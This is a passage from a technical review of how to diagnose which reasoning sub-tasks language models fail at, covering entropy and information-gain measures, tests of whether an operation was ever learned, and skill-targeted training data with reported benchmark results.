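Across all four benchmarks, the post-trained version had the higher correlation in 23 of 24 comparisons. The exception was Llama-3.2-3B on SVAMP, where the post-trained version had 0.40 and the base model 0.42. But entropy can be a useful signal in base models too. Both Qwen base models had strong positive correlations on GSM8K, perhaps because their pretraining data contained many worked solutions.

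Another experiment supports the claim that training causes the change. The researchers fine-tuned the base version of Gemma-2-2B on correct GSM8K solutions and tested it every 25 training steps. The correlation began below zero, rose steadily and then stayed positive. The training also taught the model a standard answer format, which could explain part of the rise if its answers had been hard to extract before.

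The signal also depends on the order of the text, not merely on traces getting longer. When the researchers shuffled the tokens of the unfinished traces for 100 GSM8K questions, correlations of 0.52 to 0.80 fell to between −0.13 and 0.02.

The correlations were lower on MATH than on GSM8K for every model in the table except the base version of Llama-3.2-3B. The paper's explanation is that the problems were beyond the smaller models' abilities. This fits the example in which the correct answer starts at 20%. The two post-trained models with 3 billion parameters had correlations near zero, and the one with 14 billion reached 0.73.

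That explanation doesn't fit the lowest score in the study. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had a correlation of 0.80 on GSM8K and −0.77 on MATH. Li and colleagues report that what appears to be the same model solves 93% of MATH-500, a 500-problem sample of MATH, using an average of 3,743 tokens. The study's 600-token limit therefore probably cut off most of the model's traces before they reached an answer. All outputs without a readable answer counted as a single category. If most completions fell into that category, the entropy would be low and the gold answer would have almost no probability, producing a negative correlation however capable the model is. This model's MATH score reflects the token limit more than its reasoning.

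Sixteen completions are also too few to estimate the probability of unlikely answers reliably. A gold answer with a true probability of 2% appears in none of them 72% of the time, and its estimated log-probability is then minus infinity unless the evaluator applies a correction. Repeating part of the GSM8K experiment with 32 completions gave similar results, but unlikely gold answers are a bigger problem on MATH.

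The paper acknowledges that it didn't test the assumption directly, because that would mean estimating the average gain at every entropy-reducing step. A positive correlation over a whole trace is weaker evidence, since the trace can still contain steps at which the model became surer of a wrong answer, and those steps matter most for diagnosis.

### Whether the criticism applies to gold-answer measures

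*The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* criticises Ton and colleagues for assuming "a coupling between intermediate model states and the ground-truth answer". Neither the training objective nor the structure of what a model has learned guarantees this coupling.

This is a strong objection to methods that use entropy alone, but it mostly doesn't apply to a measure that uses gold answers. If a step has no link to the truth, it doesn't make the gold answer easier to predict, and the gain reflects this. If an evaluator trained a supervisor on many questions like the counterexample, with steps that favoured the right and wrong answers equally often, the supervisor would learn to ignore those steps, and their gain would be about zero. Ton and colleagues' theorem also describes what happens when the link breaks, so they can't be assuming that the link holds at every step.

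The criticism does apply to how they interpret a low gain. They assume that each correct step should help predict the gold answer, so they infer that a step with no gain went wrong. They state this assumption openly, but nothing about training guarantees it. In PRM800K, even the steps that labellers marked as neutral had an average gain slightly below zero.

Replacing the supervisor with a frozen model introduces a different problem, because the theorem is about true probabilities and a model's probabilities describe what it is likely to say. In the counterexample, the step gives no information about the correct answer, so its exact gain is zero. But the average gain computed from the model's own probabilities is −0.51, because the model becomes 90% sure of an answer that is right only half the time. So an average below zero could mean that the steps misled the model or only that the model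 was overconfident.

An evaluator with gold answers for some other questions can correct for this by checking how often the model is right when its confidence is 90%. In the counterexample, this would replace both 0.9 and 0.1 with 0.5, making the gain zero. The correction requires estimating only a few numbers, so it takes far less computation than training a supervisor. It can't add information that the frozen model failed to extract from the trace.

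## Confirming that a failing sub-task was never learned

Information gain, rollouts and confidence scores can identify a sub-task that a model does badly, but they don't show why. The operation may be missing from the training data, or the model may have learned it and fail for another reason. Each likely explanation has its own test.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
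| Inherited error | Write the correct inputs into the trace | The step comes out right |
| Slip | Sample the same step many times | Some attempts are right, and the wrong ones vary |
| Operation learned only for some inputs | Vary the size and form of the inputs | Accuracy is high in some ranges and low in others |
| Failure to combine known operations | Ask for the operation alone, then inside a longer task | Right alone, wrong in combination |
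| Misread instruction | Add worked examples | Accuracy rises after an example or two |
| Operation absent from training | Fine-tune briefly and search the training data | Near-zero accuracy until training, and no material in the data from which to build the operation |

Several causes can operate at once, and the tests are generally better at ruling an explanation out than at proving one.

### Supplying the correct inputs

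In the 3x + 2y task, Llama-3-8B got 3x right on 80% of prompts, 2y on 98% and the total on 42%. Some of the wrong totals came from wrong products, so 42% understates how well the model adds.

Suppose that errors in the two products are independent, and that the total is right only if both products are. Both products are then right on 0.80 × 0.98 = 0.784 of prompts, and the success rate of the addition, given correct inputs, is

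0.42 / 0.784 ≈ 0.54.

A model that couldn't add at all would almost never produce a correct six-digit total, so 54% accuracy, though poor, shows that the model has at least partly learned addition.

The independence assumption has little effect on the estimate. Both products are right on 80% of prompts if all the errors in 2y fall where 3x was also wrong, and on 78% if none do, so the estimate stays between 52% and 54%. The second assumption is slightly false, because Ton and colleagues found a wrong intermediate step and a right total in 1.2% of samples. Removing those leaves 40.8% of prompts with everything right and lowers the estimate to 52%.

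A less obvious but more important assumption is that the prompts where the model got both products right are representative. The calculation measures addition only on those prompts, and they may be easier than the rest. If the evaluator supplied correct products on every prompt, the model would presumably still succeed on the 40.8%, and might succeed on anything from none to all of the 21.6% where it had a product wrong. Its accuracy would then be between 41% and 62%, which is far from zero even at the low end.

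Running the test directly makes most of these assumptions unnecessary. The evaluator writes the correct products into the first two lines, in the model's own format, and lets the model write the third. It is best to test all the prompts, because results from only the failed ones would reflect the hardest cases.

### Repeating the step

If sampling has some randomness, a slip should appear in some attempts at the same step and not in others. Suppose a model attempts 3 × 51290 twenty times, getting the correct product, 153870, sixteen times and four different wrong products in the other attempts. The model can evidently triple that number but sometimes makes mistakes. If 19 of the 20 attempts instead gave 153770, the error would be systematic, and more attempts would not help.

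If a model fails all n attempts at a sub-task, its true success rate is probably below about 3/n, which is 15% after 20 attempts and 2.3% after 128. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) measure what a model can do at all with pass@128, the share of problems that it solves at least once in 128 attempts. They count an attempt as a success only if its steps and its answer are both right.

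That strictness matters when answers are easy to guess. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) gave models arithmetic problems with only eleven possible answers. A blind guess is right 9% of the time, so a model that had learned nothing would almost certainly get a right answer within 128 guesses and pass a test based only on answers.

### Changing the size and form of the inputs

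The same study shows how much a score can depend on problem length. Krishnamurthy and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on arithmetic with relabelled numbers. The model had to either apply a list of operations to a starting value or, in what they call inversion problems, find the starting value from the result. One version of the model learned only to work forwards through the operations. It solved about 60% to 65% of inversion problems with two to five operations, but only 10.7% of those with six to nine, which is close to guessing. An evaluator who tested only the short problems would have concluded that the model could invert a calculation reasonably well.

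Models can also fail when an input is longer or shorter than their training examples. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained models from scratch to transform strings of four letters. The models failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or remove letters to make the output four letters long.

Length may also contribute to Llama-3-8B's errors, which clustered where one of x and y was large and the other small. On about half of all prompts, one product has six digits and the other has fewer, so their first digits are in different columns. Some tokenizers make this worse by splitting numbers into groups of three digits from the left. They split 153870 into 153 and 870 but 84036 into 840 and 36, so the groups don't line up by place value.

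This explanation is only a guess, but it is easy to check. The evaluator can compare the model's accuracy on sums of equal-length and unequal-length products, then retest the unequal ones with a leading zero on the shorter number. If the zero restores accuracy, the model's weakness is in lining up digits, and practice on sums of equal length would not address it.

### Testing the operation alone and in combination

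A model can carry out each operation in a task on its own and still fail the whole task. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with data structures, such as lists, for which a program can check the result exactly. A typical single operation inserts 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A combined task might then delete the item at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

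They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct by reinforcement learning, some on single operations and some on combined tasks, and tested them on longer problems than they had trained on. Training on combined tasks improved accuracy on those tasks, and it improved or at least did not harm accuracy on single operations. Training on single operations gave little improvement on combined tasks. The gap was widest for tasks with separate branches whose results the model later has to merge. All the models were nearly perfect at the single operations in those tasks, but the accuracy of the model trained only on single operations soon fell to almost zero as the combined tasks grew longer.

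Ordinary slips can't produce a gap that large. Independent slips add up over many steps, as they do in long addition, but a model that gets each operation right 99% of the time should still complete thirty in a row 74% of the time. An evaluator can suspect that a model is failing to combine operations when its accuracy on the longer task is well below the rate calculated this way.

He et al. offer another explanation, coverage shift. A long task produces intermediate states that training on single operations may never include, so a model that is accurate on typical lists can still make errors on those that arise partway through a calculation. The single-operation test should therefore use inputs copied from real traces.

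The 3x + 2y task has the same branching structure on a small scale, because the third line depends on the results of the first two. Asking for 153870 + 181436 in a new prompt, and then again after the two product lines, would show whether the model has trouble adding or trouble fetching the earlier results. A model that scored 95% on the first and 52% on the second would need practice at using earlier results.

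*OMEGA* (2025) offers similar evidence from mathematics. After reinforcement learning on separate skills, the models often scored above 69% on each skill but in almost all cases failed when a solution needed two of them together.

### Adding worked examples

A model may perform the wrong operation because it misinterprets the instruction. A couple of solved examples can clarify the instruction, and if accuracy then rises sharply, the instruction was probably the problem.

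Llama-3-8B probably didn't make these errors because it misunderstood the task, since the prompt contained two solved examples. But both examples used two-digit values of x and y, and their totals were 171 and 225. Adding examples with one large and one small number to the prompt would show whether the model needed help with the format of less regular sums.

If a model still fails after seeing examples, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may know each skill but fail to work out how the examples combine them. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) finds that a model has to recognise that the examples combine several skills and then match each skill to the right step. Labelling each line of the examples with its operation makes the matching easier.

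Success is also ambiguous, because a model can sometimes learn a new rule from the prompt. One check is to give the model the same number of examples of an invented operation, such as column addition with a scrambled table of digit sums. If it learns the invented operation just as quickly, the examples may have taught it the suspected operation too.

### Fine-tuning briefly

The last behavioural test is to train the model on a few examples of the operation and see how fast it improves. Experiments by Zhao and colleagues show that a model can quickly learn an operation it has never seen, so fast improvement is not reliable evidence that it already had the ability. Their test included some transformations that the models had certainly never seen. The models could generally handle these after fine-tuning on data in which just 0.015% of the examples came from the new transformations. That would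 be about 70 examples if the data consisted of every possible four-letter string.

If a model learns ordinary addition much faster during fine-tuning than it learns the invented, scrambled version, it probably already had some knowledge of addition. If both take equally long, it becomes more plausible that the model had none. The test set needs numbers that did not appear in the fine-tuning data, because a model can memorise a small set of sums.

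Reinforcement learning gives somewhat different evidence. Rewarding right answers doesn't show the model how to reach them, so it can strengthen only what the model already does at least occasionally. In the study by Krishnamurthy and colleagues, a model that had learned to work backwards solved 38.9% of the longer inversion problems. Reinforcement learning on problems of that length raised this to 96.0%, so the model already knew the method but had used it unreliably. The model that could only work forwards barely improved, from 10.7% to 11.0%.

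Even that second result doesn't show that an arithmetic operation was missing. The forward-only model could add and multiply the relabelled numbers almost perfectly, but it lacked a good way to organise the calculation.

### Evidence from the training data

If the training data are available, an evaluator can search them for the operation directly. The simplest method is to count terms. Ton and colleagues cite Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), who compared accuracy on arithmetic questions with how often the numbers in them occurred in the training data, and found that models did better with common numbers. That is a good reason to distrust an accuracy figure based only on small, common numbers. But term counts don't measure how often the training data contain multiplication, because a count of the number 24 also includes dates, prices and page numbers.

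Searching for longer stretches of text is more specific. *OLMoTrace*, by Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, does this for training sets of trillions of tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how it works:

1. The system divides the model's output into tokens.
2. From the start of each word, it looks for the longest run of tokens that also occurs in the training data.
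3. It adjusts the ends of these runs so that they don't cut words in half.
4. It discards any run that lies inside a longer one.

The second step is fast because the system uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the data sorted by the text that starts there. Looking up a phrase works like looking up a word in a dictionary, and takes about 40 comparisons for a trillion tokens.

Exact matching finds memorised text well but is poor at finding the source of a method. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace, which uses exact matching, on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace beat the rival method on passages of seven tokens, but on passages of more than 15 it scored 30 to 45 points lower at ranking the true source near the top, because every changed name interrupts the match.

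Changing the numbers in a sum has the same effect. There are 810 billion ordered pairs of six-digit numbers, and writing out all their sums at eight tokens each would take about 6.5 trillion tokens. A model's training data may well not contain the exact text "153870 + 181436 = 335306", whether or not the model could learn addition from that data. Finding a match is more informative, because the model may have memorized the answer, which makes a right answer weaker evidence that it can add.

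Influence functions look for documents that affected an answer without requiring shared wording. They estimate how much the model's loss on a question q would change if training had given slightly more weight to a document z:

influence(z, q) ≈ −∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

L is the loss, which is lower when the model gives the correct text a higher probability, and ∇L is its gradient with respect to the model's parameters. H describes the curvature of the training loss. It has a row and a column for every parameter, or 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion parameters, so researchers have to approximate it. If the formula's value is negative, giving the document more weight in training would make the correct text more likely.

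*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis et al., 2024) uses influence functions to argue that models draw more on documents that demonstrate a procedure than on documents that contain the answer to the question. If so, an evaluator checking whether a model never learned division should search the training data for worked divisions and for code that divides, whatever the numbers. Influence functions can't prove that an operation is absent from the training data, because they rank only the documents the evaluator supplies, and a low score may come from error in the approximation.

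### Models trained on known data

The cleanest evidence comes from training a model on data that researchers designed. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that particular kinds of algorithm-generated data improve particular abilities. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) trained models on examples that each showed only a few closely related variables, and found that writing out intermediate variables helped the models relate variables that had never appeared together in training.

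Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of the amount of exposure experimentally. They trained models with 100 million parameters on synthetic word problems, in which the same arithmetic can appear in different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. One setting was common in pre-training, while the other was rare and appeared only in simple problems with two operations. They then applied the same reinforcement learning to every model, with half the problems from each setting.

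| Share of the rare setting in pre-training | Result of reinforcement learning in that setting |
|---|---|
| 0% | Failed to transfer |
| 0.1% | Failed to transfer |
| 1% | Transferred, even to problems with 20 operations |

The second row shows that searching the training data may not settle whether a model learned a sub-task. Pre-training used 10 billion tokens, so a share of 0.1%, if it refers to tokens, is about 10 million. A search would find plenty of examples, yet the model behaved much like one that had seen none.

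### Whether models can go beyond their training data

Whether a failure implies a missing operation also depends on how well models generalise. Most of the evidence on generalisation is about combining familiar operations in new ways, which differs from carrying out an operation that appears nowhere in the data.

The study by Zhao and colleagues covers both. Their models learned two transformations. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, which gives PPLEA. Each problem applied two transformations in a row.

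| Pairs in training | Pair in the test | Every step and the answer right |
|---|---|---|
| The same pair as in the test | A familiar pair | 100% |
| All pairs except one | The missing pair | 0.01% |
| One transformation, used twice | That transformation and a new one | 0% |
| One transformation, used twice | A new transformation, used twice | 0% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that apparent reasoning can be a "mirage", in which the model reproduces patterns from its training data. The last two rows support Ton and colleagues' assumption that a model can't carry out an operation that wasn't in its training data.

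The second row undermines the reverse inference. The training data included both transformations, though not this pair of them, and the model still failed almost every time. Its first steps were all correct. When asked to move the first letter twice, the model did the first move correctly and then got the answer wrong. Someone who checked only the second step would have concluded that the model had not learned the operation, although the model had just performed it.

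This result may not generalise far, because the models trained on at most three pairs of transformations and so had little opportunity to learn that operations can be recombined freely. Zhao and colleagues found similar trends when they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-14B, which partly answers the objection that their other models were too small, but the small number of training tasks remains a limitation.

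Their theorem also gives no reason to expect a model to fail on new combinations. It states that the loss on test questions is at most the training loss, plus 2BΔ, plus a term that shrinks with more data. B is the largest possible loss, and Δ measures how much the test questions differ from the training ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. For pairs that never occur in training, Δ is 1, so the limit is at least twice the largest possible loss, and any loss satisfies it.

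Several experiments with reinforcement learning suggest the opposite. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) first made sure that a model knew a set of invented string functions. Reinforcement learning then taught it to combine them in ways it hadn't seen, including combinations of more functions than any in that stage of training. The skill carried over to a different task for which the model knew only the single operations. Next-token training on the same data had none of these effects.

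*Composition-RL* (2026) found something similar with ordinary mathematics problems. Models trained on problems made by joining two others were more accurate on problems made from three than models trained with reinforcement learning on the original problems. Accuracy was 69% instead of 40% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and 78% instead of 58% for one with 30 billion.

These gains could reflect abilities that the models already had but rarely used. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* tests this with a known pre-training distribution made of simple rules for rewriting symbols. After reinforcement learning, the model solved new problems that the original model rarely solved even with far more attempts. This is fairly strong evidence that reinforcement learning can combine known operations into a method the model didn't have before.

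The structure of a problem also affects which combinations of skills a model learns. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Reinforcement learning helped models solve problems with more numbers and with new arrangements of the calculation. The models remained weak when most of the calculation was on the right-hand side of an expression, as in 9 − (8 − (6 − 2)). A model's subtraction would look unreliable in such problems even if it subtracts well elsewhere.

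Krishnamurthy and colleagues got a less encouraging result, which they acknowledge is in tension with Yuan's. They trained models by reinforcement learning on chains of three to five sub-problems. The models improved substantially if their earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two, but otherwise didn't improve at all, even though they could solve the individual sub-problems. The results may differ because Yuan and colleagues began reinforcement learning with combinations of only two functions, which a model is more likely to get right by chance and so be rewarded for.

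Zhang and colleagues give a broader explanation that fits most of these findings. In their experiments, pre-training covered problems with two to ten operations. Reinforcement learning on problems in that range made the models more consistent but didn't raise pass@128, so it added no new ability there. The models could occasionally solve problems with 11 to 14 operations, a range the researchers call the edge of competence. Reinforcement learning on those problems raised pass@128 on harder problems.

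A model that fails at a new combination of known operations may learn it after modest training, without being taught a new operation. There is less evidence on whether training can produce entirely new operations, and most of it is negative. *OMEGA* reports near-zero accuracy in most settings on problems that required a new kind of strategy, even after reinforcement learning. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also saw no new methods emerge, though they cite other work in which longer training seems to have produced some. Experiments with fully known data have used small models, so they are weak evidence about the limits of much larger ones.

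### When the training data are closed

Most evaluators can't search a model's training data. Zhang and colleagues note that when this data is undisclosed, outsiders can't establish which basic operations the model has already learned. Zhao and colleagues list the same problem as a limitation of their own study.

Success is still informative without the data, as Llama-3-8B's correct totals show. If a model repeatedly gives right answers that are too hard to guess, it can perform the operation, at least for inputs of that kind.

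Suppose a model fails all 300 attempts to divide five-digit numbers, with correct inputs, worked examples and no other operation in the prompt. The evaluator can conclude only that its success rate under those conditions is probably below 1%. The evaluator still doesn't know whether the training data lacked division, contained too little of it or contained bad examples.

If a model's training data are not public, an evaluator can get some evidence by testing another model whose data are public and searching those data for the operation. If the second model fails in the same way and its data contain hardly any examples, it is more reasonable to guess that the first model's data have the same gap. This is still a guess, because two models can fail at the same operation for different reasons.

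When choosing a remedy, ruling out the other causes on the list is often more important than resolving this uncertainty. New examples of division are much less likely to help a model that can already divide but can't use the result in the next step.

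## Building training data around the missing sub-tasks

If the tests suggest that a model never learned an operation, or learned it poorly, the obvious remedy is to train the model on it. Published methods differ in detail, but the procedure is roughly this:

1. Diagnose failures on questions set aside for the purpose, and count how often each sub-task went wrong. The counts form a profile of the model's failures.
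2. Divide the training budget among the weak sub-tasks according to the profile.
3. Select existing examples of those sub-tasks, or write new ones.
4. Check the answers and discard the examples that fail.
5. Mix in general data, so that the model keeps its other abilities.
6. Retrain the model and test it on questions that played no part in the diagnosis.

### Turning failures into a profile

He, Panigrahi and colleagues (2025) followed this procedure in *Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training* with small models that had almost stopped improving on MATH. They set aside 1,000 of the benchmark's 5,000 test questions for diagnosis and tested on the other 4,000.

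A process reward model first scored each step of the student model's solutions. A question counted as difficult if the last step's score or the average score was 0.85 or less, or if any earlier step scored 0.7 or less. This filter doesn't need gold answers. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, it flagged 92% of the wrong solutions, but 30% of the solutions it flagged were right. Sampling five answers and counting the question as difficult if no two agreed was much simpler and about as accurate.

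A stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, then acted as the teacher. It judged whether each of the student's solutions to about 500 difficult questions was correct and named the skills the student needed to improve, usually two or three from a list like the one Didolkar and colleagues built. The result is the missing-skill profile.

These labels are the weakest part of the method. When GPT-4o-mini checked its own labels, it rated 70% of them correct. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose only 43% of the same skills, which He and colleagues consider significant agreement for such a detailed list. The teacher answers only 69% of MATH questions correctly, and presumably fewer of the difficult ones, so it will sometimes have to explain an error in a problem it can't solve.

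A second attempt at the same question gives the teacher more evidence about what went wrong. Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Practice*, use pairs of attempts in self-play, where one model writes questions and another, the solver, learns to answer them. A third model compares a failed attempt with one that reached the accepted answer and looks for the earliest difference in their reasoning. It describes the cause of the failure without the question's specific numbers, so that the description can apply to other questions.

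One problem was to solve log₂(x − 1) + log₂(x − 5) = 3. Both attempts correctly derived x = 3 ± 2√3, but only one checked that x has to be greater than 5, which rules out 3 − 2√3. The diagnosis was that the other attempt didn't check the domain after an algebraic step. A skill label such as "logarithms" would not have identified this error, because the solver handled the logarithms correctly.

The accepted answer may itself be wrong, since it is only the most common of 12 sampled answers. To reduce this risk, the method drops a question unless the leading answer has at least 1.6 times as many votes as the next, so it keeps a question with a 7 to 4 vote but drops one with 6 to 4. Even so, after five rounds of training, the solver's majority answer was right on only 75% of 200 human-checked questions. When the majority is wrong, the diagnosing model may look for a mistake in a correct attempt.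 An evaluator with gold answers can avoid this problem. Even then, the earliest difference between two attempts may not be an error, because two sound methods can differ from the first line.

Pan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Programming with Data*, also record what kind of failure occurred. From textbooks in 16 disciplines they extracted concepts, relations between concepts, and chains of reasoning that connect them. They wrote test questions from the chains and the first round of training examples from the concepts and relations. When a model answers a question wrongly, a language model assigns the error to one of two categories:

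- A concept gap means that the model lacks or confuses a piece of knowledge in the chain. One model described what high potassium does to a heart trace but missed the underlying cause, the inactivation of sodium channels.
- A capability deficit, which the paper also calls a reasoning deficit, means that the model has the pieces but combines them wrongly. One model read a trade ruling and mistook a proposal by the United States for the panel's decision.

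This resembles the distinction between lacking an operation and failing to combine known ones. But the judge bases its decision on a single wrong answer, without testing whether the model knows the concept. Asking about sodium channels in a separate prompt would give better evidence.

### Dividing 1,000 examples

Suppose an evaluator has traced 200 failures to the step where each began and can add 1,000 new training examples. If multiplication accounts for 120 of the failures, it gets 120/200 of the new examples, or 600. The table also shows what happens if 30% of the labels are wrong, the error rate that GPT-4o-mini's check of its own labels suggests.

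| Sub-task | True failures | Examples, correct labels | Examples, random mislabelling | Examples, inherited errors blamed on addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 120 | 600 | 460 | 300 |
| Division | 40 | 200 | 220 | 200 |
| Addition | 20 | 100 | 160 | 400 |
| Subtraction | 20 | 100 | 160 | 100 |

With random mislabelling, each wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other three sub-tasks. This flattens the profile and assigns 140 examples to the wrong sub-tasks, but multiplication still gets the most examples.

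In the last column, the labeller's only mistake is to attribute half of the wrong products to the later addition that used them, like attributing the error in the first line of the 3x + 2y trace to the third. Again, 30% of the labels are wrong (60 out of 200), but this time the errors move 300 examples from multiplication to addition, which now gets the largest share although the model adds well. The overall label error rate therefore doesn't show how many examples will go to the wrong sub-tasks. It is more useful to know which sub-tasks the labeller mistakes for which others.

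Even correct labels can waste examples if the evaluator hasn't first ruled out the rival causes of failure, such as misread numbers.

Allocating training examples by number of failures also favours common operations. Suppose the model failed 120 of 600 multiplications (20%) and 40 of 50 divisions (80%). Multiplication would get three times as many examples as division. That makes sense if the aim is to raise the score on similar questions, but division needs a larger share if the aim is to teach an operation that the model can barely do.

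Something similar may have happened in the work by Pan and colleagues, who gave each discipline repair examples in proportion to its share of all errors. Judging by its scores, astronomy had about 200 test questions, while most other disciplines had about 1,000, so at the same error rate it would have received a fifth as many examples. After the repair, astronomy scores fell by up to 7 points in five of the nine models, while nearly all the other scores rose. This explanation is a guess, but it is a good reason to set a minimum number of examples for each sub-task.

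### Selecting examples or writing new ones

He and colleagues tried both ways of filling the budget. For each difficult question, their selection variant, STAT-Sel, draws five questions from the MATH training set for each missing skill, so the number of draws for a skill is roughly proportional to how often the teacher named it. The teacher wrote several solutions to each question, which produced 9,500 training examples from about 4,000 different questions.

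The synthesis variant, STAT-Syn, gives the teacher three training questions that need the missing skill and prompts it to write two new ones. The teacher solves each new question three times, and STAT-Syn keeps the question only if at least two of the solutions agree.

In one example, the skill the student lacked differed from the topic of the question. The student had to find k for an ellipse, kx² + y² = 1, given a circle through its foci. It handled the geometry correctly and reached √(k − 1)/√k = 1/√k, whose solution is k = 2, but then simplified the equation incorrectly and concluded that any k would do. A method that looked for similar questions produced another question about ellipses, while STAT-Syn, given equation solving as the missing skill, produced an equation to solve.

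Selecting existing examples takes less work than writing new ones, and the questions already have gold answers, but it can work only if the available data contains the operation. If a sub-task is unidentifiable in Ton and colleagues' sense, nothing in the model's training data will teach it, so the examples have to come from elsewhere. A teacher that writes them must be able to do the operation itself. Two matching solutions are weak evidence that it can, because the teacher can make the same mistake twice. For arithmetic, a calculator is a better check.

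The form of the examples can also depend on the diagnosis. For a concept gap, Pan and colleagues generate examples that contrast the confused concept with its neighbours. For a capability deficit, they generate worked solutions that spell out each step. To preserve what the model already knows, they add a sample of the original training data that covers other knowledge, keep the training set at its original size, and retrain from the original base model.

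Wei and colleagues adjust the mixture as the solver improves. The share of new questions aimed at a known cause is

F_t / (F_t + k F_1),

where F_t is the number of failures recorded against causes that the solver hasn't yet mastered, F_1 is that number after the first round, and k is a constant. With k = 1, half the questions are targeted at first. If the failures halve, the share falls to a third, and the remaining questions are free to expose other weaknesses. A cause counts as mastered when an average of at least 70% of the solver's answers to questions about it agree. A solver that consistently makes the same mistake could meet that standard, although later failures put the cause back on the list.

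### What targeted training achieved

The table gives accuracy on the 4,000 held-out MATH questions for two of the student models in *Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training*. The reinforcement learning came after the fine-tuning and used a method called GRPO on the MATH training set.

| Fine-tuning data | Examples | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Then reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-3B | Then reinforcement learning |
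|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 44.0 | 45.4 | 55.8 | 61.6 |
| MATH with original solutions | 7,500 | 44.8 | 46.4 | 50.0 | 61.6 |
| MATH with teacher's solutions | 9,500 | 45.2 | 47.4 | 56.6 | 61.0 |
| Selected by similarity to difficult questions | 9,500 | 46.0 | 50.4 | 57.5 | 59.7 |
| Written from that selection | 9,500 | 48.8 | 49.7 | 56.4 | 61.4 |
| STAT-Sel | 9,500 | 51.5 | 52.2 | 58.4 | 62.8 |
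| STAT-Syn | 9,500 | 50.2 | 51.0 | 59.4 | 61.8 |

Llama gained 7.5 points with the selection variant and 0.8 with ordinary fine-tuning. The fourth row is a stricter comparison, in which an embedding model was used to find training questions similar to the difficult ones, with the same number of examples and the same source of solutions. It gained only 2 points, which is good evidence that selecting questions by skill label worked better than selecting them by similarity.

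Before reinforcement learning, skill-targeted training led similarity-based selection by 5.5 points for Llama and 0.9 for Qwen. Afterward, the lead was 1.8 points for Llama and 3.1 for Qwen. But the skill-targeted versions of Qwen finished only 1.2 and 0.2 points above the Qwen model that went straight to reinforcement learning. The difference between two scores near 50% on 4,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so these two gains could easily be chance.

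The averages over nine benchmarks look better. After reinforcement learning, the two variants averaged 40.7 and 41.3 with Llama, compared with 31.8 without the earlier fine-tuning. With Qwen, they averaged 48.0 and 48.4, compared with 46.0. But two of the nine benchmarks are AIME competitions with only 30 questions each, and a question counts as solved if any of 64 attempts succeeds. Solving one more AIME question adds almost 0.4 points to the average.

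In the self-play experiments, targeted practice worked best when combined with untargeted practice. Qwen3-8B's average over five mathematics benchmarks rose from 63.4% to 69.5% when the question writer explored freely, 70.1% when every question targeted a known cause, and 72.3% with the changing mixture of the two. With the mixture, the average peaked after five rounds and fell to 71.4% by the seventh. Wei and colleagues used 600 labelled questions to choose when to stop, so in practice the method needs some gold answers.

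The largest reported gains are the hardest to interpret. All nine models in *Programming with Data* improved after the repair, by a median of 3.7 points. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 30% to 63%, partly because it had previously failed to follow the answer format. However, Pan and colleagues measured these gains on the same benchmark whose errors they had used to write the repair examples. For capability deficits, those examples break down the chain of reasoning behind the failed question, a chain that the initial training data had avoided so that the model couldn't simply recall the answer. On parts of MMLU, a general knowledge test that did not guide the repair, accuracy rose by only 0.3 to 1.8 points afterward.

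### Weak skills that the training data already covered

The teacher most often named surprisingly basic skills, such as solving equations, manipulating algebraic expressions and, especially for the smallest model, arithmetic. Most of these skills were named for both the Llama and Qwen models.

He and colleagues say, however, that the student models had already seen the MATH training set, so STAT-Sel only gave them more practice on a chosen part of it. If that was enough to raise Llama's accuracy by 7.5 points, most of the weak skills can't have been missing from the data. In this method, a "missing" skill is one that the student failed to apply. That is a much weaker claim than Ton and colleagues make when they say that a sub-task lies outside the span of the training data.

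He and colleagues offer a plausible reason why more of the same data had stopped helping. Training minimises an average loss over all examples, so once a model handles most of them well, the few it still gets wrong contribute little to the average. Changing the proportions of the training data makes those examples count for more. The skills most common in the MATH training set were also not the ones the model most often failed to apply, so counting examples in the data would have been a poor substitute for diagnosing the model.

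### Whether to remove traces with wrong steps

Developers usually discard a generated trace if its final answer is wrong. This can waste useful training material, according to *Shape of Thought*. The paper compared small models fine-tuned on human-written solutions, on a larger model's solutions that reached the correct answer, and on the larger model's solutions that reached a wrong answer. Google's Gemma-2-2B answered 17% of 500 MATH questions correctly after training on the human solutions, 23% after training on the correct generated ones, and 19% after training on the wrong generated ones.

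The wrong traces did at least as well as correct human ones, though the gap between 17% and 19% is only ten questions. One likely reason is style, since accuracy rose from 17% to 20% when the larger model paraphrased the human solutions. This suggests that models learn more easily from text that resembles their own. Another reason is that many wrong traces contained only minor errors. A small check found this in 6 out of 10 traces from one model and 7 out of 10 from another.

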